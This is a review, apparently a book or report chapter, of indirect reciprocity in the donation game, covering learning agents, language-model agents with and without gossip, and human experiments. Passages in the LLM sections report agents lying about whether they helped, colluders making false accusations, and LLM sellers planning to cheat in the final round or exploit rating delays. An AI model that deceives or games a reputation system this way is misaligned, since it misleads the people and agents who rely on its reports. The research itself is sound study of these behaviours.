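With b = 3 and c = 1, this includes any exploration rate below 42%, and the Q-learning studies here mostly used rates of 1% to 10%. The learners help because they try refusing too rarely to correct their estimates. If they cooperate just as much without reputations, they didn't need reputations to reach that level of cooperation.

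## Letting language models judge and gossip

A Q-learner may need thousands of encounters to learn that strangers repay help. A language model has already learned from human writing about favours, gossip and cheating, so it may discriminate from its first encounter. Modellers can use it as a donor, an observer that judges donors, or both.

### Running the game through prompts

Playing the game doesn't retrain the model. Before each decision, the program sends it a prompt, a text that has to contain all the information the agent is supposed to have. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) run each encounter as follows.

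1. Pair a donor with a recipient it has never met.
2. Send the donor the rules and payoffs, both agents' names and resources, the donor's own past encounters and all public messages so far. Instruct it to maximise its own long-run payoff.
3. Ask for a short justification and a choice to cooperate or defect.
4. Tell the recipient what the donor did, and ask it for a message to everyone.
5. Record the payoffs, add the message to the public log, and let both agents write a reflection that goes into their later prompts.

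An agent's only memory is the text the program copies into its next prompt, so a modeller can make a recipient's record unreadable by leaving out the lines about that recipient.

The donor can receive a recipient's reputation as a list of past acts, as gossip, or as a label such as "good". If a language model playing the donor gets only a list of acts, it has to supply its own assessment rule, and the modeller has to infer that rule from the model's choices.

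### Passing strategies between generations

In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, an early study of this kind, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) gave 12 agents 10 units each and let donors give away any share of what they had. The recipient got twice the amount given. Donors saw what the recipient had given in its last turn as donor, what the agent it gave to had given before that, and so on, up to three steps back. After 12 rounds the richer half survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. Each run lasted ten generations.

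Over the generations, agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet became richer on average, those built on GPT-4o became slightly poorer, and those built on Gemini 1.5 Flash changed little. Even with Claude, cooperation grew in only three of five runs. In those three, first-generation donors gave 50% to 54% of their resources, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that cooperation grows only if donors are generous enough at the start, but five runs are too few to establish such a threshold.

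Their measure of cooperation, final resources, also magnifies small differences in generosity because gifts compound. Agents end with 394 units on average if every donor gives half of its resources, and with 931 if every donor gives 60%.

When donors saw only one step back, cooperation increased less with Claude and not at all with Gemini. The agents may have used the longer history to tell justified refusals from unjustified ones, or simply to learn how generous the population was.

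It is also unclear whether selection caused the growth. Newcomers built on Claude were often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read, while newcomers built on GPT-4o were often less generous. Cooperation could therefore have risen or fallen just because each model tends to make the strategies it reads more or less generous. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) adds the missing control, a condition without selection.

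### When gossip can sustain cooperation

Zhu and colleagues worked out when agents who care only about their own payoffs should help others. They looked for subgame-perfect equilibria, in which no agent could gain by changing its own strategy at any point in the game. The answer depends on whether the agents know when the game ends and on who learns what a donor did.

| Monitoring | Who learns of the donor's act | Known last round | No last round |
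|---|---|---|---|
| Private | Donor and recipient | All defect | All defect |
| Perfect public | Everyone | All defect | Cooperation possible if γ ≥ c/b |
| Gossip | Donor and recipient, who then tells the others | All defect | Cooperation possible if γ ≥ c/b |

If agents know which round is last, the final donor has no reason to help. The donor before it then has no reason either, and the same argument applies to every earlier round. Under private monitoring, no agent that could help the donor in return ever learns that the donor helped.

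The condition on the discount factor γ comes from agents alternating between the two roles. If everyone helps, a donor pays c now, receives b in its next turn, pays c again, and so on. The total is

−c + γb − γ²c + … = (γb − c)/(1 − γ²).

A donor that refuses to help gets 0 if everyone refuses to help it from then on. Helping is therefore at least as good if γ ≥ c/b, which is one third in the running example. Gossip can make cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it, because universal defection is still an equilibrium.

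The strategy in the printed proof for gossip needs correcting. Donors refuse anyone whom a recipient has ever reported for defecting, and recipients report every refusal, even Ben's refusal of a known defector such as Dev, which brings back the scoring dilemma. If donors instead judge the reports by simple standing, the condition γ ≥ c/b is sufficient as long as recipients report truthfully.

### Eight models with and without gossip

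In the gossip protocol, which Zhu and colleagues call ALIGN, the recipient chooses one of five tones (praising, neutral, mocking, complaint or criticism) and writes a public message of fewer than 150 words in that tone. The messages stay in the log permanently and don't directly change anyone's payoff.

The main test used nine agents, all running on the same model, with b = 5, c = 1 and γ = 0.99. Every pair met once, for a total of 36 encounters, and each agent was the donor in four of them. In the version without a last round, the prompt described the game as endless, although the program stopped it at the same point. The table shows how often donors helped, averaged over five runs.

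| Model | Endless game, no gossip | Endless game, gossip | Known last round, gossip |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Chat models* | | | |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 0% | 94% | 0% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% | 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 0% |
| *Reasoning models* | | | |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 2% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 0% | 73% | 0% |
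| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 0% | 69% | 0% |

Without gossip, an agent that wants to maximise its own payoff should always refuse to help. DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat's helping rate of 0% is therefore correct, and GPT-4o mini's 36% is a reasoning error. GPT-4o mini also almost always helped when the game had a known last round, so its 99% with gossip is weak evidence that it took reputation into account.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that reasoning models cooperate when it is in their interest, whereas chat models often cooperate even when it isn't. The cleanest comparison is DeepSeek-V3.1, which they ran with its thinking mode on and off. The two versions behaved almost identically in this game, but in a Prisoner's Dilemma where both agents choose at once and then gossip about each other, the thinking version cooperated 100% of the time and the chat version 68%. It is less certain which of the other models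 count as reasoning models. Zhu and colleagues include Qwen3-235B-Instruct, but another study described below treats a smaller Qwen3 Instruct model as non-reasoning.

The models also gossiped differently. After a refusal, reasoning models mostly criticised the donor, while chat models mostly wrote neutral comments.

Two other games resemble business dealings. In an investment game, the program triples whatever an investor sends to a partner, who then decides how much to return. DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner invested 70% of its resources with gossip and nothing without it, while Kimi-K2-Instruct invested nothing either way. In a market with six sellers and six buyers, gossip raised the share of high-quality goods from 11% to 99% with DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner. It made almost no difference with o4-mini, whose sellers already offered high quality 82% of the time.

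### Exploiters, colluders and liars

To test whether agents withhold help from defectors, Zhu and colleagues added a greedy agent that always refused to help and never gossiped. The others helped it less and less as reports about it accumulated. In another test, two colluders refused everyone, praised each other and falsely accused the rest. With most of the models, ordinary agents still earned more than the colluders, partly because they could compare the accusations with their own experience.

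Some false gossip arose without an attacker. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite thanked a donor who had just refused to help, and Qwen3-235B-Instruct denounced one who had just helped. Modellers should count such errors because they work like misread actions in mathematical models.

Letting donors report on themselves did more damage. The recipient still posted its own message, so a lying donor risked contradiction.

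| Model | Helped, recipients' reports only | Helped, donors also report | Donors' reports that were true |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 98% | 94% | 97% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 73% | 22% | 49% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 94% | 15% | 15% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 69% | 0% | 36% |

Zhu and colleagues describe cooperation here as generally robust, but it collapsed with three of the eight models. In one run, a Qwen agent refused to help in the first round but claimed that it had helped. Its stated reason was that conflicting reports would leave later donors unsure whom to believe.

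### Newer models that see only a record

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, in four games where individual and shared interests conflict. Agents changed partners every round and saw what each new partner had done in the last three rounds, but they did not gossip. After each round, there was an 80% chance that the game would continue.

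On a scale where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates, the models averaged 0.07 when they had no record of their partner's acts. Seeing that record raised the average to 0.32. Also seeing what the partner's earlier partners had done lowered it to 0.23, although observers need such context to recognise a justified refusal. The models averaged 0.59 when they played repeatedly with the same partner, and 0.80 when contracts let them pay one another for cooperating.

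The models punished defection, refusing 80% to 100% of partners who had defected in the previous round. But they also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with newcomers who had no record, which gives an agent little reason to earn a good record. Cooperation also rose when another round became less likely, the opposite of what the theory predicts.

These results are much weaker than those with gossip, but the two studies differ in several ways. Tewolde and colleagues mixed different models in one population, and the benefit of cooperating in their Prisoner's Dilemma was only twice the cost, compared with five times in Zhu and colleagues' game. Testing whether gossip itself makes the difference would require using the same models and payoffs with each kind of information.

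### How language models judge a refusal

Asking a model to judge donors is a more direct way to find its assessment rule. In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) gave each of 21 models 43,200 short stories in which a donor helps or refuses to help a person the model already considers good or bad. The model had to call the donor good or bad.

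Nearly all the models approved of helping a good person and disapproved of refusing one. Most also approved of helping a bad person, but the models were split on refusing one. Older and smaller models tended to condemn the refusal, as image scoring does, while newer and larger ones tended to excuse it, as simple standing does. Only Llama 3.3 70B came close to stern judging. Grok 2 and Gemini 1.5 Pro followed no consistent rule when the recipient was bad.

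Pires and colleagues then simulated 100 agents who choose among the usual three strategies and all adopt a model's judgments, with b/c = 5 and 1% errors. With public reputations, the agents helped at these rates under the four standard rules.

| Assessment rule | Rate of helping |
|---|---|
| Stern judging | 96% |
| Simple standing | 75% |
| Image scoring | 51% |
| Shunning | 24% |

Llama 3.3 70B's judgments therefore produced the most cooperation under public assessment. Under private assessment they produced almost none, while Claude 3.5 Haiku's judgments, which are close to image scoring, kept cooperation at a moderate level. GPT-4o's judgments are close to simple standing, but it sometimes judged it good to refuse to cooperate with a good person. Cooperation under its judgments was low, which shows how much a small deviation can matter.

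Pires and colleagues also told some models that their verdicts could influence others and that their goal was to maximise cooperation. All of these models moved towards image scoring. When reputations are public, simple standing produces more cooperation than image scoring, so this instruction could reduce cooperation.

The trend towards simple standing may not extend to more abstract questions. Wei and colleagues asked GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge players in three-person games, with the two actions labelled X and Y to avoid loaded words. Both models' judgments were close to those of image scoring. They excused more refusals after reading a summary of what the leading eight norms have in common, especially when both co-players were bad. When only one was bad, they still usually judged a good player who withheld help to be bad, so defectors could exploit a group that relied on their judgments.

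### Reputation systems for agents that trade

Markets give sellers a reason to look for weaknesses in a reputation system. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026), every language-model seller planned to cheat at the end of the game, when a bad rating could no longer hurt it. About 23% planned to be honest in small sales and cheat in large ones, and 16% planned to exploit the delay before ratings appear. Nobody had instructed them to. This fits the refusals by Zhu and colleagues' reasoning models when they knew which round was last.

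Ratings may also be scarce or fake. *Anduin* (2026) counts fewer than 4,000 voluntary ratings on public blockchains, and one operator can invent many identities to praise itself. The paper's proposed system ignores ratings and derives reputation from completed payments, starting with the sellers a buyer has already paid. A cheat can still fake a reputation, but has to spend real money among those sellers and their other customers to do it.

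### Wording, familiarity and small populations

Results can change with the wording of a prompt. Zhu and colleagues' main gossip runs included a hint on how to check whether a strategy is an equilibrium. Removing it lowered the average rate of helping across the eight models only from 86% to 83%, but LLaMA 4 Maverick's rate fell from 94% to 58% and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's rose from 60% to 91%. With five runs per model, some of these changes may be due to chance. Pires and colleagues found that verdicts also varied with the names, apparent gender and region of the people in the story, and above all with what the recipient needed. A modeller should repeat each test with several wordings and report how much the results vary.

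Models may also recognise a famous game and repeat the textbook answer. Tewolde and colleagues suspect this may be one reason their models did best in the Prisoner's Dilemma. One check is to change the payoffs so that the textbook answer is wrong. With b = 5 and c = 1, cooperation is an equilibrium only if γ is at least 0.2. Zhu and colleagues ran the gossip game with γ above and below this threshold.

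| Model | γ = 0.1 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 0% | 80% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 1% | 97% | 98% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 52% | 65% | 73% |
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 100% | 99% |

The first two models clearly responded to the incentives, and GPT-4o mini did not. Even so, the models may have learned what the gossip meant from their training text. When recipients could send only a 1 or a 0, with no agreed meaning, o4-mini's rate of helping fell from 98% to 20%. The rate returned to 99% once the prompt explained that 1 meant approval. Four models helped about as often with these explained signals as with full messages, but the other four helped 13 to 33 percentage points less often.

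Populations of nine or twelve agents are also much smaller than the markets such agents might join. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) simulated users who copy whichever strategies earn most, with Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. Large groups ended up mostly selfish in all three games, while groups of four kept some cooperation in two of them. This suggests that cooperation may be harder to sustain in larger groups, but the games were group tasks such as paying into a common fund, so they didn't test reputation.

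Population size also affects what agents can see. Nine agents can read all 36 messages, but a large population's log would not fit into a prompt. Zhu and colleagues suggest retrieving only the messages about the current partner, but such a search can miss some. A modeller could test the effect by hiding a partner's record from the donor with probability 1 − q. If the condition for learning agents, γq > c/b, also holds here, models that respond to incentives should stop helping when q falls below about 20%.

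## Checking the models against human behaviour

Models of discrimination assume that donors consider how a recipient has treated others, and most of the stable norms also require people to know the context of a refusal. Experimenters have tested both assumptions by paying volunteers to play the donation game in conditions that mostly rule out direct reciprocity.

### Help for those who have helped

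*Cooperation through image scoring in humans* (Wedekind and Milinski, 2000) reports the first of these experiments, with 79 Swiss students in eight groups of about ten. In each of six rounds, every student was a donor once and a recipient once. A donor could give up 2 francs so that the recipient got 4. The students knew one another only by pseudonyms, and the experimenters told them that direct reciprocity was impossible. Before deciding, donors saw all of the recipient's earlier choices. In seven of the eight groups, recipients who got money had higher image scores on average than those who got nothing.

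*Cooperation through Image Scoring* (Russell, Stoilova and Dosoftei, 2020) repeated the experiment with six groups of ten and found the same preference for helpers. It also identified nine earlier partial replications, all with the same main result, although five came from members of the original team. It did not reproduce a second finding, that people who seldom gave were choosier about whom they helped, so modellers shouldn't assume this.

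It is less clear how many participants helped everybody. The figure in the replication is 8 out of 60, but its sample sizes imply 18. Participants made only five or six decisions each on average, so some who always helped may have been discriminators who met only recipients with good scores.

In *Social status and group norms*, Seinen and Schram (2001) also found that many donors responded to a recipient's record, even though they knew it came from dealings with third parties. They suggest that indirect reciprocity may contribute to the development of group norms.

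People also reward help that goes outside the group. *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* (Milinski, 2016) describes an experiment in which players could also donate to UNICEF. Those who donated publicly received more help from other players in the next round, and players gave far less when nobody would learn of it. Most models count only help within the population, so they leave out this way of earning a good reputation.

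The evidence from group tasks is mixed. Milinski reports that players kept contributing to a common fund when rounds of the group task alternated with rounds of the donation game, because other players refused to help non-contributors in the donation rounds. Contributions collapsed once players learned that no more donation rounds would follow. But in *Groups and scores*, Duca and Nax (2018) tested several ways of scoring players within a group game, and cooperation declined under all of them. One possible reason is that a player in a group game can't withhold help from one defector without also withholding it from everyone else.

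### Whether people excuse a justified refusal

*Cooperation through indirect reciprocity* (Milinski, Semmann and colleagues, 2001) tested whether people use image scoring or standing, in 23 groups of seven. One member of each group had secret instructions never to help anyone. Observers who use standing should excuse donors for refusing to help this player, whereas those who use image scoring should penalise them.

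Participants penalised donors who had refused the constant refuser almost as often as image scoring predicts, and much more often than standing predicts. These donors also helped others more, as if to repair their reputations. They would have had no reason to do this if they had expected others to excuse the refusal. More information about the context made no obvious difference, probably because everyone had already watched all the earlier encounters.

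Milinski and colleagues suggest that standing may require too much working memory. In the later review, Milinski adds that image scoring works better when information is missing. Someone who has helped 20 times and refused 5 times has a score of 15, and an observer who missed a few of those acts would still consider that person good. An observer who uses standing may be unable to judge a refusal without knowing about one particular earlier act.

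### How much donors know

Seinen and Schram's participants could meet the same person again, so direct reciprocity may have contributed to their results. In *Cooperation among strangers with limited information about reputation*, Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels (2005) avoided this by never pairing the same two people twice. Their 192 students played 14 rounds. Helping gave the recipient $1.25 and cost the donor $0.25 or $0.75.

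| What the donor knew | Helped at a cost of $0.25 | Helped at a cost of $0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75% | 19% |
| The recipient's last act | about 66% | about 35% |
| That act and its context | 86% | 46% |

The percentages in the middle row are calculated from published averages and exclude recipients who had no record yet. Gaudeul and colleagues recalculated those in the last row from the original data.

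With no information, c/b exceeds q, so nobody should help, yet three quarters of donors did at the lower cost. This contradicts models in which only future rewards sustain help. Knowing the recipient's last act increased helping at the higher cost, but not clearly at the lower one. Donors helped most at both costs when they also knew the context of that act, although there were only two sessions per condition.

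The next table shows how often donors helped when they knew the context.

| What the recipient had last done | Helped at $0.25 | Helped at $0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Helped someone who had helped | 91% | 66% |
| Helped someone who had refused | 80% | 49% |
| Refused someone who had refused | 75% | 32% |
| Refused someone who had helped | 50% | 29% |

Bolton and colleagues argue that context promotes cooperation because donors can recognise justified acts. But the evidence that donors excused justified refusals is weak. The differences between the last two rows could be due to chance, and at the lower cost they are based on fewer than 20 encounters.

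Context hardly changed how donors treated recipients who had refused to help. At the higher cost, donors helped 31% of these recipients with context and 30% without it. Context mainly benefited recipients who had helped, raising their chance of receiving help from 43% to 60%. Standing doesn't explain this increase, because under that rule helping always earns a good reputation, whatever the context.

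Donors also responded to how others had treated them. When helping cost $0.75 and donors knew nothing about the recipient, 39% of those who had received help in their last turn as recipient helped, compared with 12% of those who had not. Standard discriminators ignore this experience, so models may need to include it to reproduce human behaviour.

### Whether people look for context

Most experiments show donors the context whether or not they want it, but Swakman, Molleman and colleagues (2016), in *Reputation-based cooperation*, let donors choose whether to see it. Their 160 participants played 100 rounds in groups of ten. A donor who gave lost 200 points, and the recipient gained 250. Donors saw the recipient's last three decisions, and in 12 of the 16 groups they could also look up what the recipient had known when making one of those decisions.

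Donors mostly looked up refusals, which accounted for 62.5% of requests when the information was free and 87.5% when it cost 5 points. They asked most often about recipients with mixed records. Those who looked up a refusal were more likely to excuse it if the recipient had refused someone selfish. These results support models in which people judge refusals by their context, although many participants relied only on what the recipient had done.

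The published counts imply that donors looked up context in roughly half of their decisions when it was free, but in only about a tenth when it cost 5 points, a fortieth of the cost of helping. A model that gives every observer the context for free may therefore greatly overestimate how much people use it. Average rates of helping were 48% without access to context, 51% with paid access and 60% with free access, but these differences could be due to chance.

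Gaudeul and colleagues tested their theory of second-order strategies with 168 participants, who stated what they would do for each of the four possible records. Helping cost either a fifth or two fifths of the benefit. These were their strategies in the last round.

| Strategy | Participants |
|---|---|
| Always help | 48 |
| Refuse anyone whose last act was a refusal | 46 |
| Refuse only those who refused a refuser | 19 |
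| Refuse only those who refused a helper | 16 |
| Never help | 18 |
| Any other strategy | 21 |

The theory predicts only the first four strategies, and 77% of participants used one of them. However, these are also the only four strategies that help everyone whose last act was to help, so the match mainly confirms that people reward helpers. Only 16 participants excused justified refusals while condemning unjustified ones, and 19 did the reverse. The data fit a mixture of strategies much better than a population in which everyone follows the same norm.

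A third of the participants changed strategy between rounds 5 and 11, before anyone had learned what they or anyone else had earned. They therefore can't have been copying successful players, which is how agents change strategy in many models. Random exploration or a better understanding of the game would explain the changes more easily.

Some communities have made the exception for justified refusals explicit. Bolton and colleagues cite the economist Avner Greif's account of 11th-century Mediterranean traders, who agreed never to employ an agent who had cheated one of them. If such an agent later traded as a merchant, others could cheat that person without being considered cheats. The traders kept one another informed by letter, which may have made the rule easier to apply than it is for strangers in a laboratory.

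### Ratings and group membership

In *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity*, Tateishi and Imada (2026) asked whether people pay more attention to context within their own group. They grouped 604 people in Japan by their preference for paintings by Klee or Kandinsky. Participants then rated donors in 16 scenarios from 0 (bad) to 100 (good). In each scenario, the recipient had helped in either all or none of the last five rounds.

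Participants rated donors who refused a good recipient about 16 points lower than those who refused a bad one, whom they rated roughly neutrally. They rated helpers favourably in either case, but about 4 points higher if the recipient was good. This pattern is closest to standing, under which refusing a bad recipient leaves the donor's reputation unchanged. Participants may have found context easier to use here than in the 2001 experiment because they only had to judge a scenario, not play the game as well.

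The recipient's reputation affected ratings of helpers by about 6 points more when helper and recipient both belonged to the participant's own group than when both belonged to the other group. Group membership made no clear difference to how participants used context when judging refusals. People therefore use context outside their own group too, and a model that restricts it to the group would overstate the effect of group membership.

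In one comparison, participants said they were more willing to give to a donor who had refused a good recipient than to one who had refused a bad recipient, the reverse of their ratings. Tateishi and Imada have no clear explanation, and the choices were hypothetical. Most models assume that people help those they rate highly, so a modeller who uses human ratings as reputations should check whether the ratings predict actual help.

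### Helping when nobody can see

When everyone has a visible record, a donor who helps a good recipient may be rewarding that person or improving their own reputation. Seinen and Schram (2006) found that many donors considered their own record as well as the recipient's.

Engelmann and Fischbacher (2009), in *Indirect reciprocity and strategic reputation building in an experimental helping game*, separated the two motives. Each of their 80 students had a visible record for only the first 40 or the last 40 of the 80 rounds. The record showed the student's last five decisions as donor. A donor who helped lost 6 points, and the recipient gained 15.

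| Donor's record | Helped recipients with a visible record | Helped recipients with a hidden record |
|---|---|---|
| Visible | 74% | 69% |
| Hidden | 37% | 32% |

Donors whose records were hidden couldn't earn a reputation by helping, but they still helped about a third of the time and favoured recipients with good records. Some people therefore discriminate even when they have nothing to gain. Donors whose records were visible helped twice as often, which supports the assumption that people also help so that others will help them.

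The small difference between the columns supports models in which donors trust strangers. But participants treated strangers much like average recipients, whereas the usual discriminator strategy treats strangers as if they had good records.

Participants who helped in four of their last five turns gained an average of 2.42 points per round, compared with 1.92 for those who helped in all five. Occasional refusals can also increase an agent's payoff under tolerant scoring.

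A quarter of the participants never helped while their record was hidden but helped several times while it was visible. The usual three strategies can't represent such people, because none of them depends on whether others can see the donor. Leimar and Hammerstein had predicted that donors who considered only their own score would do well, and the payoffs were consistent with this. The 23 participants who helped at least twice as often when visible, and who didn't clearly favour good recipients, earned 1.23 times the average. The 19 who favoured good recipients but responded less to visibility earned 0.69 times the average.

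Engelmann and Fischbacher conclude that evolution would favour the first group and eventually undermine cooperation. Their experimental design probably exaggerates this group's advantage, because everyone spent half the session unable to improve their reputation by helping. In *Indirect Punishment and Generosity Toward Strangers* (2009), Ule, Schram and colleagues found that generosity to strangers paid off only when people could also punish unhelpful strangers.

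### What short experiments cannot test

None of these experiments can test evolution over many generations. If Engelmann and Fischbacher's participants had left offspring in proportion to their payoffs, the group earning 1.23 times the average would have grown from 29% to 35% of the population in one generation, and the group earning 0.69 times the average would have shrunk from 24% to 16%. But payoffs depend on who else is in the population, so the payoffs would have changed in the next generation. Sessions of an hour or two are also too short to show the slow drift towards unconditional cooperators that lets defectors return in many models.

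Private assessment is largely untested as well. In most of these experiments a computer displayed accurate records, so participants could judge the same act differently but rarely disagreed about what had happened. An experimenter could test whether disagreements spread as they do in the models by showing observers occasional false reports and asking each of them for an opinion of every other player.

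These experiments also don't test the threshold q > c/b, because none of them varied visibility in small steps. Bolton and colleagues compared full information with none, and Engelmann and Fischbacher hid the same people's records for 40 rounds at a time. With Engelmann and Fischbacher's payoffs, c/b is 0.4. An experimenter could use those payoffs and hide each recipient's record at random in 70% of encounters for some groups (q = 0.3) and 50% for others (q = 0.5). If the threshold applies to people, helping should be much more common in the groups with q = 0.5, although some participants would probably help in both.
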